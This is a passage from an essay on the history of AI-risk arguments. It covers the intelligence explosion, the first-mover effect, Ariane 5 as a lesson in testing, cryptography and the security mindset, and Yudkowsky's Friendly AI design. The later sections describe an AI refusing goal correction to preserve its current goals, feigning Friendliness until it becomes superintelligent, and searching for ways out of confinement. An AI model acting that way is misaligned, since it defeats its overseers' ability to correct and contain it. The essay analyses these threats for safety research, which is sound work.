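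The analogy is weaker where it assumes that k stays constant. k hardly changed during Fermi's 28 minutes, but an AI might use up the easy improvements first. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treated the pace as depending on both self-improvement and the diminishing returns that work against it. Small changes in k matter a great deal. If k started at 1.0006 and fell by only one millionth with each generation, growth would stop after 600 generations at a level about 20% above the start. If k rose instead, growth would be faster than in any pile. In 2006 nobody could measure k for an AI or predict whether it would rise or fall, so the analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible without showing that it is likely.

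Yudkowsky gave two reasons besides the pile to expect sharp jumps in intelligence. He noted that humans have only about three times the brain of a chimpanzee and six times the prefrontal cortex, yet have achieved vastly more. He also imagined a promising demonstration that attracts $100 million, which pays for a thousand times as much computing power. Neither case requires an AI to improve itself. He admitted that he could not make a precise calculation from a well-confirmed theory, but he thought sharp jumps more likely than not.

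### Zero nonrecoverable errors

"Get it right the first time" appears in the 2001 plan's table of conservative assumptions. The futurist assumes that an AI is vulnerable and that somebody can always pull the plug on the first version if anything goes wrong. The designer of Friendly AI instead assumes that the first version to reach greater-than-human intelligence must get there with "zero nonrecoverable errors".

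This requirement is less demanding than the slogan suggests. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to make hundreds of mistakes, and much of his plan is about finding and correcting them. He prohibited only errors that would destroy the means of correction, such as one that made the AI stop wanting to be Friendly before anyone noticed. The "first time" also means the first time an AI passes the point of no return, so developers can build, test and discard any number of earlier versions that stay short of it.

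Yudkowsky's table set out what designers should plan for, but he was slower to draw a practical conclusion from it and still wanted to start programming soon. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI he had not said "Stop" in 2001, because he did not feel, at a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill him.

### The first mover

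By 2006 Yudkowsky was applying the requirement to get it right the first time to the whole world as well as to a single project. He wrote that some project had to build a Friendly AI at its first attempt, ahead of any less careful rival. He based this on what he called a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first passes some threshold, such as self-improvement with k above 1. The effect requires the first AI past the threshold to be able to destroy humanity if it is unFriendly, and to protect humanity from later, hostile AIs if it is Friendly.

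His example was the human species, which ended up with all the technology because it reached it slightly before its cousins. How much a small lead matters depends on how fast the leader grows. If an AI's abilities double every two days, a project that is 30 days ahead is 15 doublings ahead, which makes it more than 30,000 times as capable as its nearest rival. If they double once a year, the same lead makes it about 6% more capable. The first-mover argument therefore depends on the reactor argument, because a small lead matters this much only if growth is fast compared with the gaps between competitors.

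It also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries to itself. Hanson argued against the effect in a June 2011 debate with Yudkowsky. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson added that the result probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

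Yudkowsky thought that without a first-mover effect, it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly, and researchers could copy one another's successes. But they would have to persuade most of the field, whereas a first mover has to succeed only in one place and at one time. He planned for the first mover but required that the plan leave people no worse off if the sudden jump never came. He worried more about strategies designed for slow growth, because they would fail catastrophically if growth turned out to be fast.

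### Repair and testing

"Get it right the first time" combines the claim that nobody can repair the system after launch with the claim that tests before launch cannot reproduce the conditions after it. If repair were possible, developers could launch the system and correct problems as they appeared, and if tests could reproduce the later conditions, they could keep testing until they had found every fault. Critics who favour trial and error therefore need to refute only one of the two claims.

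Yudkowsky supported the claim about repair with a scenario in which programmers start out more intelligent than their AI and can change its code without its consent. Once the AI is more intelligent than they are, it may resist correction and will probably win. Bostrom repeated the point at the beginning of *Superintelligence*, writing that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so there would probably be only one chance. In both versions, the AI actively opposes its operators rather than simply being out of their reach. The reactor comparison does not cover this, because a runaway reactor does nothing to keep the control rods out.

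Yudkowsky illustrated the claim about testing with Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and to build the result into them as their basic values. While such an AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing what people want, so it behaves well in every test. A superintelligent AI with its own nanotechnology might satisfy the same recogniser by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Its values would be the same as during the tests, which it would have passed only because it lacked the power to do anything else. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues likewise warned that a dangerous design may look safe at first.

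In practice, one of the two claims can be true without the other. Baker and colleagues could not hold their assembly still beyond prompt criticality to measure it, because it would have blown up in a fraction of a second. They measured it in less reactive states and extrapolated, assuming that the effects of their adjustments added up. They could check this assumption only roughly, and only in the safe region. Then they dropped the slug repeatedly, pulling out a neutron absorber a little further each time, until the first bursts appeared. They could tolerate a mistake because they expected a slug stuck in the middle to cause an explosion equivalent to a few ounces of high explosive, and they were about 40 feet away behind a five-foot wall of concrete and earth.

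Extrapolation of this kind is the natural answer to Yudkowsky's testing problem. It requires both small steps whose failures people can survive and a theory of how behaviour changes with power. Nobody had such a theory for AI, and the steps are not small if an AI's intelligence jumps as k passes 1.

### Ariane 5

Spaceflight is less prominent in the founding texts than one might expect as a comparison for a system that has to work the first time, given that spacecraft engineers face both problems. When Yudkowsky introduced the phrase in 2001, he contrasted it with pulling the plug and did not mention spacecraft or Space Shuttle software. His 2006 discussion of the first-mover effect does not mention them either. He worked out the reactor comparison instead, and readers who want to know what spaceflight would add have to turn to the engineers' own records.

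One of the best documented failures, that of the European rocket Ariane 5, was already available to him. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study in system engineering, puts the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay to the programme.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to the two guidance units that measured the rocket's position and movement. One was active and the other was a backup, running identical software on identical hardware. The failure went as follows:

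1. A routine in each unit calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The routine served to align the unit before lift-off and had no purpose during flight.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, the rocket for which engineers had written the software. The value became too large for the 16-bit format into which the program was converting it, whose upper limit is 32,767.
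3. The backup unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required.
4. Within one data cycle of 72 milliseconds, the active unit did the same for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

The backup was a sensible precaution against chance faults. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, both will fail about once in a million flights. A design error shared by both units removes this benefit, as it does with three copies of a faulty program. The Inquiry Board criticised a bias throughout the programme towards protecting against random failure. The shutdown rule came from the same way of thinking. Switching off a unit makes sense when it is broken and a healthy one can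 take over, but on Ariane 5 the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working.

The engineers had examined the code and found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was wrong for one of those three, horizontal velocity, and nobody seems to have checked the assumption against the path that Ariane 5 would fly. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the units' specification.

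The case supports the claim about repair. After a shutdown the units could not restart in flight, because a moving rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate, and about two seconds later the vehicle was breaking up. But the programme could correct the software after losing a year, while Yudkowsky's nonrecoverable error leaves nobody able to try again.

The Ariane 5 failure gives less support to the claim about testing. Engineers could not reproduce the whole flight on the ground, but they could have fed simulated acceleration signals into a guidance unit while rotating it on a turntable. The Inquiry Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. In the full flight simulations, the testers had replaced both guidance units with software models. The turntable test was possible because engineers knew the planned path and could have specified the dangerous condition in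 advance. Yudkowsky's smiling-face example is harder to test because the testers would have to reproduce the options open to a mind more capable than their own.

The history of its software is the part of the Ariane 5 case closest to his worry. The alignment routine had worked well on Ariane 4, where it kept running after lift-off so that a crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, as happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, and the Inquiry Board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The routine's good record came entirely from slower flights. The Board recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct, and plan backups that account for software failures.

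## Cryptography and attackers as a model for AI risk

The fault that destroyed Ariane 5 was triggered by accident, when the rocket flew faster than its predecessor. Cryptographers assume that someone is always looking for faults, and their best ciphers hold up very well against such attackers. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a file so that an opponent with millions of times its computing power cannot read it by trying keys. Some writers on AI risk asked whether people could protect themselves against a superhuman machine in the same way.

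Nick Szabo thought that strong enough defences would make a program's intelligence and goals irrelevant. Wei Dai came to believe that the defences would never be strong enough and that complete security would require an account of goals anyway. Luke Muehlhauser applied only the security engineer's way of thinking to proposals for safe AI.

### Early comparisons

Dai was thinking along these lines by the mid-1990s. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* he wrote that his interest in AI came before his involvement with the Cypherpunks, who promoted cryptography as a protection for privacy and a limit on government. He started with Vinge's novel, then worked on Crypto++, which he believed was the first general-purpose open-source cryptography library. His study of cryptography then drew him into the Cypherpunks.

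He later wrote for both audiences. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his posts to the Cypherpunks from 1994 to 1996, to SL4 (a mailing list about superhuman intelligence) from 2002 to 2008, and to the discussion site LessWrong from 2009.

Other writers described AI risk in terms of attacks before they drew analogies to cryptography. In a July 2002 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could "hack into" the minds of the people around it even if it respected every digital and physical security precaution.

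Clear comparisons with cryptography itself had appeared by December 2010, when Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* recommended the field for its good record with problems that look impossible. Szabo made his argument in early 2011. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, from about the same time, suggested that AI safety might require progress on the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the information it works with. The computer scientist Butler Lampson had posed this problem in 1973. These comparisons came about a decade after Yudkowsky's toll bridge.

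### Why cryptography favours the defender

Szabo took symmetric-key cryptography as his standard. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which both encrypts and decrypts the message. Cryptographers assume the attacker knows exactly how the cipher works and lacks only the key.

Such an attacker can always try every key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose the attacker owns a billion computers that each test a billion keys per second. Together they would test about 3.2 × 10^25 keys a year and need nearly 11 trillion years to test every key. On average, they would find the right key halfway through, after about 390 times the present age of the universe.

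The defender can make the attacker's search much longer with little extra computation, since each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. The Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40% more work from the defender and gives the attacker 3.4 × 10^38 times as many keys to search. Key bits therefore give cryptographers a unit for measuring a safety margin, which Yudkowsky's bridge analogy lacked, but they measure only the margin against an attacker who tries keys one by one.

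Exhaustive search is the slowest attack, and a clever opponent will look for a shortcut. Szabo's answer was the one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two prime numbers. You can work out 7,907 × 7,919 = 62,615,533 with a pencil, but someone who has only the product and tries each prime in turn will reach 7,907 on the 999th attempt. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still quick, but this kind of search is hopeless.

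The formal definition is stricter. A function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. A computer can calculate f(x) from x in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.
2. Every polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices, almost always fails to work backwards. Given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, its chance of finding any input with that output shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the length.

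Szabo's argument depends on the word "every" in the second condition, which covers algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, including any that a superintelligence might invent. Theorists have also proved that any one-way function can be used to build secure symmetric-key encryption. So if one-way functions exist, there is encryption that no attacker with feasible computing power, however intelligent, can break.

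When Szabo wrote, nobody had proved that one-way functions exist, and he stated his claim as a conditional. Even a proof would not show that the ciphers people use are secure. A function that appears to be one-way may also turn out not to be. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so multiplication is not one-way against quantum machines. Shor needed an idea rather than more computing power, and a superhuman mathematician would be expected to have such ideas.

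Quantum computers weaken symmetric ciphers much less than public-key ones. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm would find a 128-bit key in roughly 2^64 steps, and defenders can restore the original security margin by doubling the key length. Szabo therefore treated public-key cryptography, which relies on problems such as factoring, as a separate case with its own condition.

### Szabo's locks

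Szabo claimed that if people could protect computers against malware as well as symmetric ciphers protect messages, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has". He dismissed most other questions about AI as vague or irrelevant and thought the security of property rights mattered most.

Szabo emphasised property because he expected enormous numbers of specialised programs to take over nearly all valuable work, while people lived on income from the machines they owned. This arrangement works only if the owners stay in control, and he pointed out that some owners were already losing control of their computers because of poor security. He also expected specialised malware to break into systems long before anything like a general intelligence could. The success of general-purpose language models counts against that prediction, but his case for strong defences does not depend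 on it, because a defence that stops every program will also stop a general one.

In this version, the attacker is any hostile program, whether a criminal wrote it or it acquired hostile goals by accident. The defenders protect their computers and everything they own or control through them, and the remedy is better computer security.

Some researchers Szabo knew believed they could make computers safe from viruses. On most computers, a program can do whatever its user can do, so a card game can read the user's letters and send them to a stranger. Security researchers proposed giving each program only the files and connections it needs. The game would then get only a window to draw in, so its author's honesty would matter much less. Programmers who followed the idea thought it had spread slowly partly because of inertia and partly because users had to understand more about their systems.

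The main advantage of Szabo's version is that it does not depend on what a superhuman AI would want, which nobody could say in 2011. Szabo could leave the opponent's aims out of his threat model and describe only its abilities, as cryptographers do when they assume that an attacker can make any feasible calculation.

Cryptographic access control works best for programs that need little access. Someone who wants a program to manage their savings must let it move the money. Cryptography can confirm that an instruction to the bank came from the authorised program, but not that the instruction was in the owner's interest. The more useful an AI is, the more such powers its owner will have to give it, and the less protection access control can provide.

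### Dai's two objections

Dai first raised a more practical difficulty. He thought the economics of security favoured the attacker in every field except cryptography, in both computer and physical security. Szabo had linked to research on virus-safe computing, but it was a 2004 report about Windows XP, and eight years later malware was infecting the latest operating systems with little difficulty. Large companies and governments had strong reasons to protect their networks and spent billions doing so, yet intruders, some of them amateurs, still got in.

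OpenSSH and OpenSSL struck him in particular. Both were written specifically to provide security, yet both had contained flaws that opened holes in the systems running them. A better example than any he had came soon after, in April 2014, when OpenSSL's maintainers announced the Heartbleed bug, a missing length check that had let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The flaw was in the program surrounding the ciphers, which were themselves sound, as the encryption had been in Anderson and Needham's cash card case.

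Dai saw little hope that people could protect their property from something more intelligent if defenders were losing to human attackers. He therefore suggested thinking of Friendly AI as an offensive approach to security, which takes over the world instead of defending each computer in it. His suggestion repeats the first-mover argument, here as a response to the weakness of defence.

The same evidence can count against Dai's remedy, because a Friendly AI would itself be software. A critic in The New Atlantis, who had studied AI, computer security and software verification, ridiculed the idea that anyone could guarantee how very complex software would behave, let alone that it would be "friendly". Programmers had not even managed to clear malware from the servers of simple blogs. One of Dai's readers wrote that a Friendly AI would stay friendly only until some human worked out how to abuse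 it.

Dai accepted much of this. He thought it highly unlikely that a human team could build a Friendly AI in time to matter without taking unacceptable risks, and he favoured more indirect methods. His argument from the record of computer security therefore gives more reason to doubt Szabo's plan than to prefer Yudkowsky's.

Dai's other objection would apply even if the defenders were winning. Suppose he lives in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but so convincing that he gives up his own goals and adopts the AI's. It is hard to say that his property is secure, even though nobody has broken a lock or forged a title deed. The AI might do the same to one of his robot servants, which would then work for the AI while believing it still worked for Dai. Dai asked how anyone could define whether a person or a machine had been "subverted"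 without referring to its goals.

The owner of ordinary software can detect possible tampering by comparing the program with a trusted copy and looking for unexplained differences. This test doesn't work for anything that learns. A person changes with every conversation, as would an intelligent robot, and most of the changes are legitimate. To distinguish education from subversion, somebody has to specify which changes are improvements by the standards of the person or the robot's owner. A designer of Friendly AI faces much the same question, since the AI has to keep good goals while it repeatedly rewrites itself. Dai concluded that fully solving security was not very different from solving Friendliness.

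He made this claim only about security in its most general form. A bank can encrypt its customers' records, and an operating system can prevent a card game from accessing a user's letters, without any theory of goals. The objection applies where the attacker works by persuasion, or where what is being defended has a mind that is supposed to change.

In Dai's version, the attacker is a superhuman AI with goals of its own, and people have to defend their judgement and the loyalty of their machines as well as their belongings. Dai's remedy is to give the right goals to the AI that comes to dominate. Dai and Szabo started from the same cryptography but reached opposite conclusions about whether goals were worth studying.

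### Szabo's answer

In a brief reply in the comments, Szabo now described computer security and law as the two most important things to study about the alleged threat. He considered law the real "offensive approach" to security. He wrote that millions of people had developed it over more than a thousand years, and that people with a real diversity of values tested it every day. He did not believe a philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it.

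Unlike a lock, the law covers cases in which an owner has to grant someone real power. It punishes a trustee who was entitled to move the money but moved it into his own account, and this doesn't require anyone to know what trustees secretly want.

But somebody has to be able to enforce the law. A lawyer among the readers pointed out that law is carried out by police officers and other individuals, who often have little interest in its abstract principles. He added that law has back doors too, since legislators can cancel a court's rule by passing a statute. Another reader noted that the financial industry frequently outmanoeuvres its regulators, and that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong. He thought civilian control of the armed forces was a closer comparison, but he attributed the decline in coups in developed countries more to changes in ideology and technology than to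 law. He agreed that if people could easily enforce laws on new AI systems, the situation would be fairly manageable even if the systems had inhuman goals, but he saw no guarantee that people could do so.

This objection concerns the main weakness of Szabo's second remedy. Courts work because the state is much stronger than nearly everyone who appears before them. A superhuman AI might be stronger than the state, and law's long and impressive record comes entirely from disputes among human beings.

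Szabo also proposed talking about a program's goals more exactly by using postconditions, which programmers sometimes write. A postcondition is a statement that must be true when a program finishes. For a sorting program, it is that the output contains the same items as the input, in the right order. Szabo imagined a world in which computers always checked postconditions and other software ignored the output of any program that had violated one. The check would work whether the program had failed through a bug or through malice. But it requires someone to write down what counts as a correct result, which is easy for sorting and very hard for advice about how to live. Melo and colleagues met the same difficulty with their judge program.

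Szabo still held that "goals" and "friendliness" were hopelessly vague. Dai answered with the history of cryptography. Cryptographers have several competing definitions of "secure", and a scheme can satisfy one of them and still let an attacker steal information in a way its designer did not anticipate. These problems remained after decades of work by hundreds of specialists, whereas the study of AI goals had barely begun. Dai asked why AI goals in 2012 should be called hopelessly vague when cryptographic security in, say, 1980 was not. Another participant replied that the existing definitions of an AI's goals were hopelessly vague for the purpose of building a Friendly AI.

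Dai asked Szabo how much hope there was that defences against malware could become as strong as symmetric-key cryptography. Szabo thought that naming a probability would be false precision, but said that the goal was at least clearly stated, so people could begin to gather evidence for and against it. He also considered whether somebody would build a general AI before specialised programs had taken all the work it might do, and saw too little evidence to distinguish the probability from an arbitrarily low one. Much of his disagreement with Dai came from this estimate, because a person who expects only specialised programs has less reason to fear one that can out-argue a philosopher.

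### Muehlhauser and the security mindset

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, which MIRI published in 2013, quoted Schneier's 2008 *Wired* essay *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*. Schneier had also reprinted the essay on his blog.

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, argued that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how somebody could make them fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier registered to its owner. People paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier first read about it, he thought it would be better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

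The liquid works as its makers intended, and the identifier leads back to the liquid's registered owner. But the police want to know who owns the object, and they can learn that from the identifier only if people paint nothing but their own belongings. A product tester who checked that the liquid stuck, lasted and scanned correctly would never have found this problem.

Schneier described a course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach this way of thinking by having students review the security of everyday things, such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She wondered who else could have collected it, whereas most customers would be pleased at how easy it was.

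Muehlhauser complained that much of the writing on machine ethics and AI safety showed the engineer's habit of asking how a solution would work instead of "How will this solution fail?" His example was a text-only AI adviser that achieves a patient's stated goal in a way the patient would never have wanted. MIRI hoped to hire people who would also ask why a mathematical definition might miss what people really care about, and whether they could break a result.

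In this version, the attacker is a colleague. Somebody proposes a design, and other researchers attack it on paper before anyone builds it. The threat is the project members' overconfidence, and the remedy is to recruit people who are good at finding flaws. This requires much less than Szabo or Dai asked for, since it needs neither unbreakable computers nor a theory of goals. It is also useful whether or not the finished AI would ever oppose anyone.

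It is also harder to distinguish from good engineering. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that competent engineers think about failure all the time, and one cited the engineer Henry Petroski, whose book *To Engineer Is Human* is about that. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, tried to preserve the distinction by separating two kinds of failure. Engineers ask what happens if the sideways force on a building exceeds some figure, or if lightning strikes a power line, while security professionals ask what happens if an intelligent person deliberately games the system. Cahalan added that the natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice it can be better to listen to the engineer.

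His distinction is sound for most software. As Schneier observed in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research*, most vulnerabilities don't show up in normal operation, only when an attacker exploits them. Muehlhauser's adviser doesn't fit neatly on either side. It has no intent to game anything, but its harmful answer isn't an accident like a lightning strike, because the program selected it as the one that best met the stated goal. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a later restatement on a website that explains ideas about AI safety, compares a burglar who gets creative about a flaw in a defence to an AI more intelligent than its designers, which may find unforeseen ways to optimise whatever it is optimising.

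Petréa Mitchell, another of Schneier's readers, similarly noticed that in ordinary programs, asking how somebody could accidentally do something they did not want to do is often nearly the same as asking how somebody could break the program on purpose. She thought colleagues might take the first question better because it does not suggest that their users are criminals. If she was right, a reviewer can get much of the benefit of the security mindset without believing there is an attacker.

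Muehlhauser himself qualified the security mindset. He thought it made no sense to be infinitely sceptical of results that might help, and told researchers to think in probabilities. A determined critic can find some conceivable failure in any proposal, so finding one does not show that the proposal is worse than its rivals. A commenter on Arbital took the objection further, arguing that people who recommend the security mindset often make an unstated assumption about how the burden of extra work compares with the damage from attacks. The commenter thought this balance was quite different in AI than it usually is in security. Some existing approaches to controlling AI had defects that would probably rule them out even without a subtle attack, such as making the systems a hundred times as expensive.

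The remedy also depends on finding the right people. Schneier suspected that cryptography or safecracking was far easier to teach than the security mindset. In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one speaker worries that only people who already have the mindset can recognise who lacks it. If so, a manager with only an ordinary programmer's caution would have trouble choosing a competent adviser, and might hire somebody who merely talks a lot about risk.

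## Building an AI that never becomes an opponent

Cryptographers assume there will be attackers because they cannot control whether attackers exist, but the builders of an AI can influence whether it becomes an opponent. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that their task was to avoid creating an opponent at all, and that a defence designed to work after the AI had turned against its makers would come too late. He kept this position in his later work, although he replaced most of the theory behind it.

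### Djinns and golems

Yudkowsky thought that people's fears about AI owed a lot to older stories. In one kind of story, a djinn or the Devil grants a wish to the letter and ruins the wisher. Someone who asks for renewed youth becomes a baby, or a Galápagos tortoise if the wish was for a long life. The djinn resents taking orders and chooses the reading that suits it. In the other kind, a golem, an artificial servant, fails to understand what its maker wants. It digs a ditch ten miles long, or polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper.

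Yudkowsky pictured the possible readings of a wish as points in a space. Readings that satisfy both the letter and the spirit lie close together in the middle, and those that satisfy only the letter are scattered around the edge. In a diabolic misreading, the servant's own desires push it towards the edge. In a golemic misreading, the servant cannot tell good readings from bad ones and picks a poor one at random. He complained that much of the debate about AI consisted of people adding clauses to a wish while others thought of new ways to misread it.

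He did not think more careful wording would help. People who decide to cross a street never worry that they will misinterpret this as a decision to pave it over, because the same mind makes the decision and carries it out. The difficulty arises when one mind imposes a wish on another.

The superintelligence that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces has no grudge against its makers, and it may understand perfectly well what they meant. Yudkowsky (2008) warned against expecting this understanding to save anyone. The code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to check the code and return it if it looks wrong. The AI will care about what its programmers meant only if they write code that makes it care.

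### Why an AI would resist correction

An AI can therefore come into conflict with its programmers without resenting them. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it refuses, but only two if it agrees. Refusing better serves the goals it has now, so it refuses, even if the programmers added the third goal by mistake.

In the 2001 plan, Yudkowsky tried to prevent this by making the AI uncertain about its goals. It would treat them as hypotheses about something outside itself, roughly what its programmers would want if they were thinking clearly, and would treat the programmers' statements as evidence. In one of his imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI infers that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But because it has been wrong about its goals before,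 it asks first, reasoning that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake.

A correction is useful information to such an AI, at least while its programmers know more than it does. In a May 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that he would trust a programmer more than an infant Friendly AI, which would probably understand morality and the real world no better than the programmer did. This reason to defer to programmers weakens as the AI matures, so its goals must be sound by the time it knows more than they do.

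### Unity of will

Self-modification also limits what programmers can dictate. The AI in the 2001 plan reviews all its own code and treats each line only as evidence that some programmer thought it was a good idea. A programmer cannot give the AI a lasting craving for ice cream just by writing it into the source code, because the AI will remove the craving if it sees no reason for it.

To enforce a rule that the AI considers a mistake, the programmers need a second rule to protect the first, and more rules to stop the AI from reasoning its way around those. Yudkowsky called this the Adversarial Swamp. Every gain in the AI's ability becomes a new danger, and the programmers start to prefer a less intelligent AI.

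He blamed the "adversarial attitude", his name for the beliefs that lead people to expect an AI to be hostile as a human might be. Its opposite is "unity of will", in which the AI and its makers reach the same decisions because they share the values behind them. The programmers try to reproduce in the AI whatever led them to have a wish, instead of ordering it to fulfil the wish. Programmers have faults, so the AI was to share the will of an idealised altruistic human rather than theirs.

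Unity of will requires both sides to think about the AI in the third person. When John Doe says that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. People make this substitution automatically, and it sets them against one another. But two people deciding whether to trust a third can usually reach much the same answer. Yudkowsky expected an AI without evolved selfishness to be able to discuss its own reliability as if it were judging somebody else's.

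Yudkowsky also did not want to stop the AI from changing its goals. He wanted it to be free to change them but to have the same reason not to as Gandhi, who was free to become evil but cared about people and knew that they would suffer if he did.

### Two kinds of paranoia

Yudkowsky raised the objection that this approach amounts to trusting the machine and hoping for the best. He answered it by distinguishing the "adversarial paranoid", who fears rebellion or betrayal, from the "professional paranoid", who expects everything to go wrong at once, followed by something nobody had thought of. The 2001 plan is therefore overdesigned to allow for flipped bits and programming errors, either of which could make a Friendly AI no longer Friendly.

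A Friendly AI has as much reason to fear such faults as its programmers do. If they asked it about another AI of similar design, it would presumably say that the other AI was new and untested, and that safeguards seemed like a good idea. It should reach the same conclusion about itself.

The AI should support safeguards even if they get in its way. Suppose a safeguard reduces the AI's usefulness by 1 unit if the AI is Friendly and prevents a loss of 1,000 units if it is not. The safeguard is then worth having whenever the chance that the AI's goals will fail is more than about one in a thousand.

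Yudkowsky worked this out in most detail for a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. Hiding something could occasionally be right, such as when the programmers were about to damage the AI's goals by mistake. But a future version of the AI that believes it should hide its thoughts is more likely to have developed bad goals than to have caught its programmers in an error. A safeguard that this version could switch off whenever it felt justified would be of little use, because its judgement has probably failed. The present AI should therefore want a safeguard that blocks every attempt to hide something, including the few justified ones.

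An AI that understands this reasoning can extend it to cases its programmers never listed. It can work out that it should not disable the interface they use to change it, or present data to them in a misleading format. If somebody deleted the safeguard, the AI could reinvent it. A rule that the programmers imposed from outside would catch only the kinds of concealment they had foreseen, and would not improve as the AI did.

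An AI's agreement to a safeguard proves little, because an AI with bad goals would give the same answers as one with good goals. Yudkowsky expected that a mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would feign Friendliness until it became superintelligent. The agreement is valuable only if the AI gives it while its goals are still good and it produces something that a later, hostile version cannot undo, such as a tamper-proof log.

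He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would have to make correct moral decisions despite false information, planted bugs, and having half its mind and all its safeguards turned off. The testers would act much like attackers, but the AI would share their interest in finding its weak points.

### The indispensable protection

The 2008 chapter makes the case again without relying on sympathy between programmer and machine. The argument runs as follows:

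1. An AI's intelligence might jump suddenly and leave its makers far behind.
2. A safety technique therefore must not assume that programmers can monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, threaten it with superior military force, or keep control of a reward button that a smarter AI could take from them.
3. Without those powers, people's safety depends on what the AI wants. In Yudkowsky's words, "The indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt you."
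4. Other defences cannot replace this one, because an AI that wants to do harm will look for ways round them: "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security."
5. Designers should also assume that the AI can rewrite all its own code. If it ever wants to stop being Friendly, the design has failed at that moment, even if something prevents it from making the change.

The last point runs against normal security practice, in which a lock has done its job if a burglar tries it and gives up. Unlike a burglar, an AI that looks for a way to harm people, even without malice, is running a search that its own designers set in motion. Yudkowsky compared such designers to people who point a shotgun at their own foot and pull the trigger. Changing the AI so that it doesn't run the search is therefore more important than strengthening the barriers around it.

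A Friendly AI might also reduce the danger of a sudden jump by choosing to improve itself slowly. In Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago pile, the AI's own goals would then serve as the control rods.

This position keeps the reliability engineer's diligence about bit flips, bugs and human error, but adds the expectation that the AI will help its inspectors, which a bridge cannot do. It also applies the security expert's pessimism to the design. Arbital repeats Schneier's remark that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break, and warns that designers may unconsciously avoid thoughts that would expose flaws in their own work. In security, a good design withstands attackers when they arrive, but Yudkowsky holds that if the project itself produces an attacker, the designers have already made a serious mistake.

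### If the goals are wrong

This position is awkward for someone who told designers to assume that the programmers have made mistakes and that no one can read the AI's thoughts. Under those assumptions, the AI's goals could be wrong without anyone knowing, and a project that relied entirely on those goals would have no other way to stop it.

Yudkowsky replied that the primary precaution, though not the only one, should be an AI that does not choose to hurt humanity. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a short page last edited in 2017, he allowed backstops such as confining the AI or cutting it off from the Internet. He advised designers to begin as if these backstops did not exist, so that they would not be distracted from making an AI that is safe however much power it has. Similarly, engineers put a containment building around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, but they still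 design the core not to melt.

Some arithmetic shows why the order matters. Suppose the goals turn out wrong one time in ten, and confinement also fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen one time in a hundred. But an AI with bad goals may search for a way out, and if it is much more capable than its makers, it will nearly always find one. The risk is then back to almost one in ten, and confinement adds as little protection as the second guidance unit did on Ariane 5. Better goals reduce the risk whether or not the failures are independent.

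The same arithmetic supports a second line of defence while the AI is still weaker than the people confining it, because the confinement may hold. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a superintelligence and much weaker for the period before one exists. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the hope that one brilliant idea will solve the problem and calls for defence in depth, in which several imperfect layers protect against one another's failures. Yudkowsky's reply leaves room for such layers, but he expected far less from them than the essay does.

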